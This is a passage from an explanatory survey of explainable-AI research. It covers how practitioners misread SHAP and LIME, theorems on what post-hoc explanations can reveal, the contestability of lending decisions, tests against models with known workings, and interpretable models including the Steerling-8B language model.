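People can find a tool helpful and still misread it, so some researchers have watched practitioners use the tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some received SHAP charts, while others received a glass-box model that adds up a separate curve for each input, with charts of those curves.

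The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One saw the jump but accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", so popularity seems a risky reason to choose a method.

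Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers relabelled the charts so that the least important inputs appeared the most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Few participants in either group voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Participants with the glass-box model read their charts more accurately than those with SHAP. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later controlled experiment in which practitioners with access to such tools were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and model.

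Experts and novices both make mistakes with explanation tools, but different ones. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP charts to examine a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. Novices tended to treat the charts as the truth about the data and built stories around them. Experts started from their own hypotheses, skimmed the charts and often dismissed them. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that the charts gave them a chance to find a real fault. Novices answered 81 per cent of the questions about the model correctly and experts 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Both groups were about equally confident.

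Naqvi and colleagues also had trouble finding experts. Their first public call drew 400 respondents who scored high on an objective test of AI literacy, and almost all of them also rated their own AI skills highly. In interviews, the team found that most knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The team discarded that round and recruited again through universities, professional groups and trusted contacts. Kaur and colleagues had screened people for their 2020 survey by asking them to rate their own experience.

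## What mathematics says a post-hoc explanation can reveal

Training might help the data scientists who misread SHAP charts, but even a trained reader can't extract information that an explanation doesn't contain. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked what a perfectly careful reader could learn from an exactly computed explanation. They proved that common explanations often reveal very little about a complicated model, and identified extra facts that would make explanations more useful.

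### What an explanation rules out

An applicant who receives a score and an explanation can ask which models would have produced both. Günther and colleagues turn this question into a definition. Let F be the class of functions the applicant considers possible beforehand, such as all decision trees. Let f be the bank's actual model and x₀ the applicant's case. Then define two sets:

F_predict = all functions in F that give x₀ the same score as f

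F_explain = all functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀

The second set must be more than slightly smaller. A decision tree divides applicants into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Telling an applicant that the slope is zero rules out trees with a boundary exactly at their income. But a tree with a boundary one penny away remains possible, and it could give everyone else the same scores as a tree that was ruled out.

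Günther and colleagues therefore imagine drawing a random sample of other cases and listing every pattern of scores that functions in F_predict could give those cases. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that F_explain cannot produce all of those patterns. It is uninformative if F_explain can produce them all, however large the sample, because the applicant then knows no more about how the bank treats others than they knew from their own score.

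For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 10x² both have the value 0 and the slope 1 at x = 0, so a gradient explanation at that point is the same for both. At x = 0.5, f(x) is 0.5 and g(x) is 3.0.

A function's slope at one point helps predict its values nearby if there is a limit on its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. A limit on the slope alone is not enough. Suppose a function equals 0 at x = 0 and its slope always stays between −2 and 2. Its value at x = 0.5 could be almost anything between −1 and 1. Learning that the slope at 0 is exactly 1 does not narrow this range, because the slope could change quickly towards −2 or 2 immediately afterwards. But if the curvature is also at most 1, the value at 0.5 can differ from the straight-line forecast of 0.5 by at most ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, so it must lie between 0.375 and 0.625.

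Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function, even one with limited slope | Both slope and curvature have known limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100 per cent | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
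| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A differentiable function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the slope does and the reader also learns the counterfactual's score |

The negative results all arise because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy the explanation and still do anything elsewhere. SHAP scores, for instance, depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one value with the applicant. A deep tree can put any finite list of other people into tiny boxes that avoid those cases, then change their scores without affecting the applicant's explanation. An anchor with 95 per cent precision allows exceptions, which could include everyone the reader asks about.

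Two kinds of explanation avoid this problem even for very complex models. An anchor with perfect precision describes a region where the decision is always the same. The nearest counterfactual does too, because anyone closer to the applicant would receive the same decision as the applicant. But search programs usually find a close counterfactual without a guarantee that it is the closest.

Günther and colleagues also proved that if one explanation of these types is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. For anchors, the proof assumes that they do not overlap.

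The positive results require the reader to know the limit on the model's complexity, so a bank would have to disclose it with the explanation. The limit also has to be tight. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight boxes, while a tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion. SHAP counts as informative for both, but for the deeper tree it may rule out too little to notice. How much information an informative explanation carries is an open question.

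Even for a very simple model, an informative explanation may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose the refused applicant knows that the invented bank uses a table of eight cells, with applicants spread evenly across them. From the SHAP scores, the applicant can work out that the three other short-history scores must add up to 0.60 plus twice the score for a long history at £20,000. This rules out many tables, but it allows both tables compared in the loan example, which disagree about whether an income of £30,000 is enough.

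### What attribution scores cannot answer

Applicants often want to know whether raising a particular input would raise their score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examined whether feature attributions can answer such questions. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over a set of baseline cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

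Suppose a user wants to tell from income's attribution score whether the model's output rises or falls with income near the applicant. Any rule for this has two success rates, one for rising models and one for falling models. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each rate on the model of each kind where the rule does worst, and prove that the two rates cannot add up to more than 1. No rule can therefore have a higher total than a coin toss, which is right half the time on both kinds of model without using the score.

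The theorem has two conditions. First, the baseline must include some cases outside the range of incomes the user is asking about, which it nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for linear models the scores do reveal the model's behaviour.

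A model with income as its only input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's score is 0.40 and the average is 0.60, the attribution is −0.20, whether the score is rising, falling or flat at the applicant's income. With more inputs, we can still build a model that combines any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution for one input.

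A positive attribution therefore does not prove that raising the input would raise the output, nor does an attribution of zero prove that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be true, but the theorem shows that the scores alone could not support it.

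Such failures might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images, and picked 20 test cases per dataset. They then varied one input at a time and compared the model's response with what each attribution method suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

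These experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice. They also suggest that a simple local method can succeed where SHAP fails, although users cannot know in advance when it will. *VARSHAP* (2025) introduces a method of the same name, which is designed to remove SHAP's dependence on how the model behaves far from the case being explained.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: deciding exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input, and a user wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 when the input changes by up to 0.05. For one input, their formula gives a detection rate of about 92 per cent after five random queries, with no false alarms. For ten inputs that may act together, a detection rate above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 queries. A bank could easily run that many, but an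 applicant who has only a refusal letter cannot query the model.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

To have a refusal reversed, an applicant has to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, asked what evidence should persuade a bank by its own principles. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repayment and approves those above a threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, listed here from strongest to weakest.

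| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the facts: this person would repay | Relevant facts that the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The applicant's true details do not justify the decision | Wrong input data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about some similar case | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
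| Somewhere inaccuracy | The bank's probability estimate is wrong for some similar case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

LIME, anchors and counterfactuals reach only the two weakest levels, even when the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct. Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved them at £30,000. If applicants this similar deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval at £30,000 rather than the refusal.

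LIME provides even weaker grounds for challenging a refusal. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. If LIME's line fits the model well enough, the bank's estimates must be wrong for at least one similar applicant. But if an estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.32 when it should have fallen, the decision stays the same under a threshold of 0.50. An anchor that conflicts with a sound rule about who deserves credit also points to a mistake among similar applicants, but not necessarily in this applicant's case. Since nearly every model makes some errors, a bank could admit all this and still uphold the refusal.

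Applicants have a much stronger case when the input data was wrong. If the bank recorded the wrong income and the model approves the corrected application, the bank can defend the refusal only by questioning the model it relies on. To make this case, applicants would need to see the data the bank used and query the model with corrected values.

Facts outside the model can also justify reversing a decision. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The submitted text alone may have justified the flag, but the drafts change what the evidence as a whole supports. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that using additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it optimally. Real institutions often can't. A bank has no model for every document an applicant might bring, so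 the applicant has to argue that the document matters.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, find counterfactuals more useful than Freiesleben and colleagues do, partly because they ask only whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it should overturn the decision. Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, an ethical ground that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. If an employer's model would have selected someone for an interview had they been white, that fact concerns their own case and may be enough to demand a review, even if the model's prediction was accurate.

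Other cases need more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs and was rejected after personality tests. Even if he could show that a better test score would have led to an interview, he would still have to show that his condition caused the low score and had little bearing on the work.

The applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. Many can be true at once, and an employer could tell a candidate that having a PhD would have changed the decision without disclosing that being of a different race would have too. Testing race and sex separately can also miss a problem, because a model might reject a black woman, a white woman and a black man but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of changes soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,023 of them.

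Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who understands it. The number must be limited because unrestricted queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. To help people find errors in their data, they recommend simply showing them their records.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

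If a bank retrains its model with a different random seed, the new model may be just as accurate overall but reverse the decision about a particular applicant. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a reason to contest a decision.

Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure, and 70 would approve the applicant while 30 would refuse. If the applicant's details justify approval, 30 models are wrong, and if they justify refusal, 70 are wrong. If the bank picks one of the models at random, it therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of making the wrong decision. In general, the minimum probability of error is the smaller of the two shares.

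This is only a lower bound. If all 100 models agree, the bound is zero, although they may all have learned the same mistake from the same data. A 70–30 split also doesn't prove that approval is right, so it seems to support human review more than automatic approval. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to tell applicants how much their models disagree. To do this, banks would have to train a set of good models chosen without regard to the applicant's case.

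Models can also reach the same decision by relying on different inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every input. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio carry overlapping information, so one good model may rely more on income and another more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so it can't be stable.

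Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the data cannot separate two inputs. Averaging gives a more stable account of which inputs models trained on the data tend to use, but a rejected borrower may want to know which inputs the deployed model used. The core theorem concerns importance across all of a model's cases, so it does not establish how often the reasons in an individual refusal letter would change.

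### How far the limits apply

Günther and colleagues do not conclude that explanations are useless. A developer who sees a patient identification number at the top of a list can inspect the data and retrain the model, so an explanation that is only sometimes right may still save time. Someone who must rely on an explanation they cannot check is in a much weaker position.

Their definition is also strict, because it covers only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Training may rarely produce the strange functions that the proofs allow. If so, a reader who knew this could draw probable conclusions from an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave that possibility to future research. Their framework covers only tabular data, so it does not settle what explanations can reveal about language models.

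Another response is to attach a guarantee to the explanation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts with the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important, adds a few others at random, and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. In one photograph, a model could recognise a loggerhead turtle from the patches that LIME selected, but adding three more patches changed its answer to "coral reef".

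Jin and colleagues' method works with any model and any attribution method. It needs 738 samples to estimate the share of additions that preserve the prediction, with 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is within five percentage points of the true share. The guarantee covers only partly hidden versions of one input, so it does not establish how the model would treat other inputs, such as another turtle or another borrower.

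Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a different guarantee for images, which is that small changes to a picture will not alter which pixels a smoothed version of the explanation marks as important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists certified attribution among the field's open problems. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since a method that always highlighted the same pixels would be perfectly stable. But stability guarantees can supply some of the missing information. Günther and colleagues proved, for instance, that a gradient becomes informative if the reader knows it stays stable near the case.

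Some philosophers argue that a reliable model needs no faithful explanation, because its record of good predictions is enough reason to use it. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) accept this argument for prediction. They add that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not prove how the world works, because a model can predict an outcome without reproducing its causes. A scientist could still treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Overall reliability is less helpful for judging a decision about an individual. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, a person contesting its decision needs reasons to think they belong to the other 5 per cent.

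A model can also test well and still have a hidden fault. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) constructed two models that perform identically on every measure of accuracy and confidence before deployment, then behave differently when conditions change. The models treat one input differently, but that input is always zero in the test data. For example, suppose two bank models are identical except that one subtracts 0.30 from the score of every joint application. If the test data contain only single applicants, the models give identical results until the bank starts accepting joint applications.

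Shakhovska and colleagues prove that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. Ordinary SHAP would also miss the fault, since the applicant and all the background cases would have the same value of zero. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding the fault before deployment requires access to the model's internals, but their proof assumes that testers see only the model's outputs on data like the test set. A tester who could query the model and thought to submit an invented joint application would see the score drop by 0.30.

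## Tests of explanations against models whose workings are known

The proofs about SHAP and similar tools apply to exact explanations, but most programs only estimate them. To test these estimates, researchers run an explanation tool on a model whose true drivers they already know and measure how closely the tool's answer matches. They have no known answer for an ordinary black box, so they must use indirect measures of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* notes that there are so many of these measures that users are unsure how to proceed.

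### Explaining a glass box

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models on a health survey of 442,067 people in the United States to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. One of the models was an explainable boosting machine, a glass box that makes predictions by adding up a separate curve for each input and extra terms for some pairs of inputs. The team could therefore calculate exactly how much each input mattered to the model overall. They then ran Kernel SHAP and LIME on the same model as if it were a black box, and compared each tool's ranking of the inputs with the exact ranking.

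They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose the exact ranking is age, general health, sex, smoking, and a tool returns age, sex, general health, smoking. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs of inputs and disagree only on general health and sex, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

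Kernel SHAP's τ rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500, which means the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from about 86 per cent to between 93 and 94 per cent. LIME's τ stayed near 0.63, or about 81 per cent of pairs, however many samples it used. A deployer can improve a Kernel SHAP ranking by using more computation, but in this test more computation did not help LIME.

LIME also did badly on the inputs that mattered most. Bin Tareaf and colleagues write that it misidentified roughly half of the ten strongest. They divided the number of inputs on both LIME's top-ten list and the true one by the number on either list, and got 0.45. That score means LIME identified about six of the ten correctly, so "roughly half" slightly overstates its errors.

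The test covers rankings for the whole survey, so a tool that ranks inputs well overall could still give one patient a poor explanation. Some of LIME's shortfall may also arise because its coefficients describe a straight line fitted near each case, while the exact importances describe contributions to a sum of curves. The team also coded categories as whole numbers for LIME, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

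The study's highest figure, 0.884, is harder to interpret because it compares SHAP scores for a different model, made of boosted trees, with the importances of the glass box. The two models made almost identical predictions, but they could still have relied on different inputs. If one relied more on general health and the other on difficulty walking, a perfect explanation of the tree model would score below 1. The gap of 0.116 could come from errors in the explanation, real differences between the models, or both. The team removed this ambiguity for Kernel SHAP and LIME by running them on the glass box itself.

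### Scrambled networks and planted cues

Researchers rarely know exactly how important each input is to a network that recognises images, so they have little to check an explanation against. They have instead altered the network or its training data so that they know at least part of what a correct explanation should show.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change completely. In a second test, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels. It memorised the wrong labels but did no better than guessing on new images, so its heat maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

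Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result: the plus and minus signs of its scores soon bore no relation to the originals, but a viewer could still make out the outline of a bird after the team had scrambled several groups of layers. The team also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures much like some heat maps, so a map that neatly outlines the bird is poor evidence that the network recognised it.

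Later work made the verdict on guided backpropagation less certain. If a photograph contains only one object, an informative heat map and an uninformative one may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, as did plain gradients. A map that doesn't depend on the model still cannot explain it, but whether a method passes the test can depend on the images used.

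A heat map can pass this test by changing when the model's weights change and still point to the wrong pixels. To detect that error, researchers plant a false cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the explanation reveals it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network gave empty backgrounds the label of the matching animal 97 per cent of the time, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds. Most of the heat maps highlighted them. The same methods could not reveal errors in the training labels. When the team mislabelled a tenth of the training images, the maps for those images looked much the same as maps from a network trained on the right labels.

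The bird test was easy in one respect, because the researchers knew what to look for, whereas an engineer checking a hospital's model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, a hospital's tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched more than 85 per cent of them to the class associated with the cue, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent.

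They then scored how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table gives the scores for images that contained the tag. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
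| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for faulty models are less encouraging when compared with the scores for normal models. On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more when the model did not use it than when it did, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily blame a sound model. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also produced the strongest false alarms.

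If the engineer inspects only images without the tag, no heat map can point to it. None of the methods detected the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there, probably because a blurred background contains no distinct object for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user named them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms. Its weakness is that users can test only for cues they already suspect.

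These results make the debugging success stories less surprising and less reassuring. A developer can easily recognise a named input such as "patient ID" as a mistake, but a scanner's faint signature in an X-ray has no name and may not be visible.

### When methods disagree

Researchers can compare explanation methods with each other on ordinary models, because the comparison does not require a known answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by asking 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement between explanations. They mostly cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Nearly all thought that scores from different methods were not comparable. Twenty-one had encountered disagreements in their work.

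Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) to models for criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs. The methods' disagreement varied widely. When the researchers compared each method's top 11 words for the news articles, most pairs of methods had fewer than one word in ten in the same position. For photographs divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95 per cent of their top regions. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, however, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

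Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because a SHAP score compares a borrower with the average applicant, while a slope measures how small changes to the borrower's own figures affect the model's output. Methods that agree can also both be wrong, since similar methods may share the same fault. The disagreements do show that a deployer can change the reasons it gives by choosing a different method.

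Practitioners had no dependable way to make that choice. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Those who saw a conflict chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was offered, and the least popular method 7 per cent. They often cited the theory behind a method, how recent it was, or how well the explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such conflicts at work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them.

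### Vendors' tools on lending models

Lenders often buy explanation software, and its quality matters to everyone who receives an adverse-action notice. FinRegLab, an American non-profit, and researchers at Stanford University tested tools from seven vendors. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, along with those for several open-source tools.

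The team built lending models from real credit-bureau records, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They asked the vendors to name the four main drivers of rejection for each of 3,000 rejected applicants. Since nobody knew the true drivers, the team tested the answers indirectly in two ways. First, they checked whether the model also rejected other applicants who resembled the rejected person on the four named inputs. Second, they improved the named inputs and checked whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when they improved four random inputs, or four closely related ones.

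Some tools did well on both tests, even with the complex models. Others picked inputs that did no better than closely related inputs, or even random ones. A lender using one of the weaker tools could send notices that name four inputs more or less arbitrarily, and neither the lender nor the applicant would realize it.

The successful tools all used a version of SHAP and picked the inputs that raised the predicted risk the most. Tools that used LIME, or that ranked SHAP scores by size regardless of sign, worked adequately on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Suppose, for example, that late payments raise an applicant's predicted risk by six points, a long credit history lowers it by five, and card use raises it by two. A tool that ignores signs would list the long history as the second reason for refusal, although it helped the applicant. A lender would not discover this mistake by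 asking its vendor only whether the tool uses SHAP.

Good tools also tended to agree with each other, particularly once the team grouped related inputs. One tool might list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, but both would lead to the same reason on a notice. This is more encouraging than the results of Krishna and colleagues, although one would expect similar methods to agree.

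The evaluation compared tools only with each other and with random or related inputs, so it could not establish that even the best tools found the true reasons. The credit bureau also required the team to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could test how well lenders translate the drivers into words. A correct list of drivers was often little use as advice. When the vendors suggested changes that might get an applicant accepted within a year, altering a few inputs often did not reverse a complex model's decision.

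Popoola and Sheppard (2026) write in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that a provider can also deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

### Using a glass box instead

Rudin argued in 2019 that important decisions should be made with models people can read, not with black boxes explained after the fact. According to Leonelli's summary in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), Rudin objected that such explanations are unstable, often unfaithful to the model, and provide no formal guarantee of accountability. The tests above support the objection about faithfulness, at least for some tools. Whether readable models are a practical alternative depends largely on how much less accurate they are.

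Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models for heart-attack screening using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than to one who has not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Earlier studies of the same survey had often reported about 0.89, and all ten models reached that level when given all 39 inputs.

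Two of those inputs were an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan. Doctors often make the diagnosis or order the scan because of a heart attack, so these inputs partly reveal the answer, a problem called target leakage. Removing the two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05.

| Model | All 39 inputs | Without the two leaking inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
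| Explainable boosting machine (glass box) | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (large pre-trained model for tables) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

After the removal, the best and worst of the ten models were 0.0045 apart, less than a tenth of the effect of the leakage. The glass box was 0.001 below the leader. It took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor. A hospital that chose a black box for its accuracy here would have gained practically nothing, and published scores near 0.89 would have misled it about how well any of the models could screen patients.

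Although the glass box could be read, it was still unfair to women. With a single threshold for everyone, it detected 75.4 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's. The boosted trees had nearly the same gap. Since the glass box is a sum of visible terms, the team could edit it directly. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. A gap remained because other inputs still carried information about sex. Adding a separate correction for each sex reduced it to 1.0. But setting separate thresholds for men and women reduced the gap in the boosted trees to 1.1 points without anyone having to read that model. The advantage of the glass box was that a reviewer could see exactly what the team had changed.

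In FinRegLab's lending tests, vendors recommended dropping a few inputs that seemed to drive racial disparities. Following this advice made the models noticeably less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated searches that included fairness as a criterion during training produced much better alternatives. Knowing which inputs contribute to a disparity is apparently not enough to remove it.

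The heart-attack result comes from one survey with self-reported answers. Even logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the leader, which suggests that the data contained few complicated patterns for a black box to capture. Like this survey, loan applications and medical records often have columns that each mean something to a person, but photographs and text do not. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a readable formula made of pixels would help little even if it were accurate.

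Language is the clearest case where Rudin's proposal is hard to apply. Leonelli writes that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" and proposes combining a language model with an interpretable one. For a benefits claim, the language model would extract facts such as income, employment and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities linking them, would then be used to assess the claim, and the claimant could challenge any link in it. The design has not been tested. Its weakest point is the translation from text into variables, which Leonelli acknowledges is unsolved. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's result will be based on the wrong income, even though each step in the network can be inspected.

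### Language models with explanations built in

Guide Labs, a company whose team includes Julius Adebayo, the lead researcher on the heat-map tests, has tried to make the language model itself more readable. In August 2026 it described the result, Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of explanation built into the model's training.

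One method traces an output to the words in the prompt by hiding each word and recording how the output changes. For most models, a prompt with a hidden word is unlike anything in the training data, just as SHAP can create a record of a nineteen-year-old with thirty years of repayments. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so a prompt with a word missing resembles its training data.

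Another traces the output to concepts. The team used software to label more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "Mediterranean cuisine". They then added a layer near the end of the network, through which most of the information has to pass as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible next token is

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

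where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c to the token y, and ρ(y) is the remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the model gives the word "refused" a score of 6.0, made up of 3.5 from "credit risk", 1.5 from "formal letters" and a remainder of 1.0. Removing "credit risk" from the sum lowers the score by exactly 3.5. With SHAP or LIME this would be an estimate, but here it follows from the arithmetic. Users can also turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes, without retraining it.

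The third finds passages in the training data that the model represents similarly to its output. Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity. A matching passage may not have caused the model to write what it did.

The company trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average score on standard benchmarks was within roughly 10 per cent of the average for open models of similar size. Those models had used between two and 16 times as much computing power, so the gap reflects both Steerling-8B's interpretable design and its having had less training. The gap could overstate how much interpretability reduces performance, but nobody has shown Steerling-8B matching the other models.

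The team made a cleaner comparison in smaller experiments, training models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer carried a small penalty that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and passed more of their output through them. The layer accounts for 4 per cent of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and the team calculates that this share would fall below 1 per cent in the largest models. These results give good reason to doubt that readable models must fall further behind other models as they grow. But Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models, and the company has a commercial interest in the approach, so a much larger model from another developer would be a more convincing test.

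The guarantee is also narrower than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests, because most of Steerling-8B is still an ordinary neural network. A reader can see that "credit risk" added 3.5 to a word's score, but not how the network computed the relevance of credit risk. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

The concept labels can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. A reader could still use the arithmetic to predict correctly the effect of turning "sports" down, but if they trusted the label, they would not know that gender had affected the output.

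## Experiments on whether a language model's stated reasoning is true to its computation

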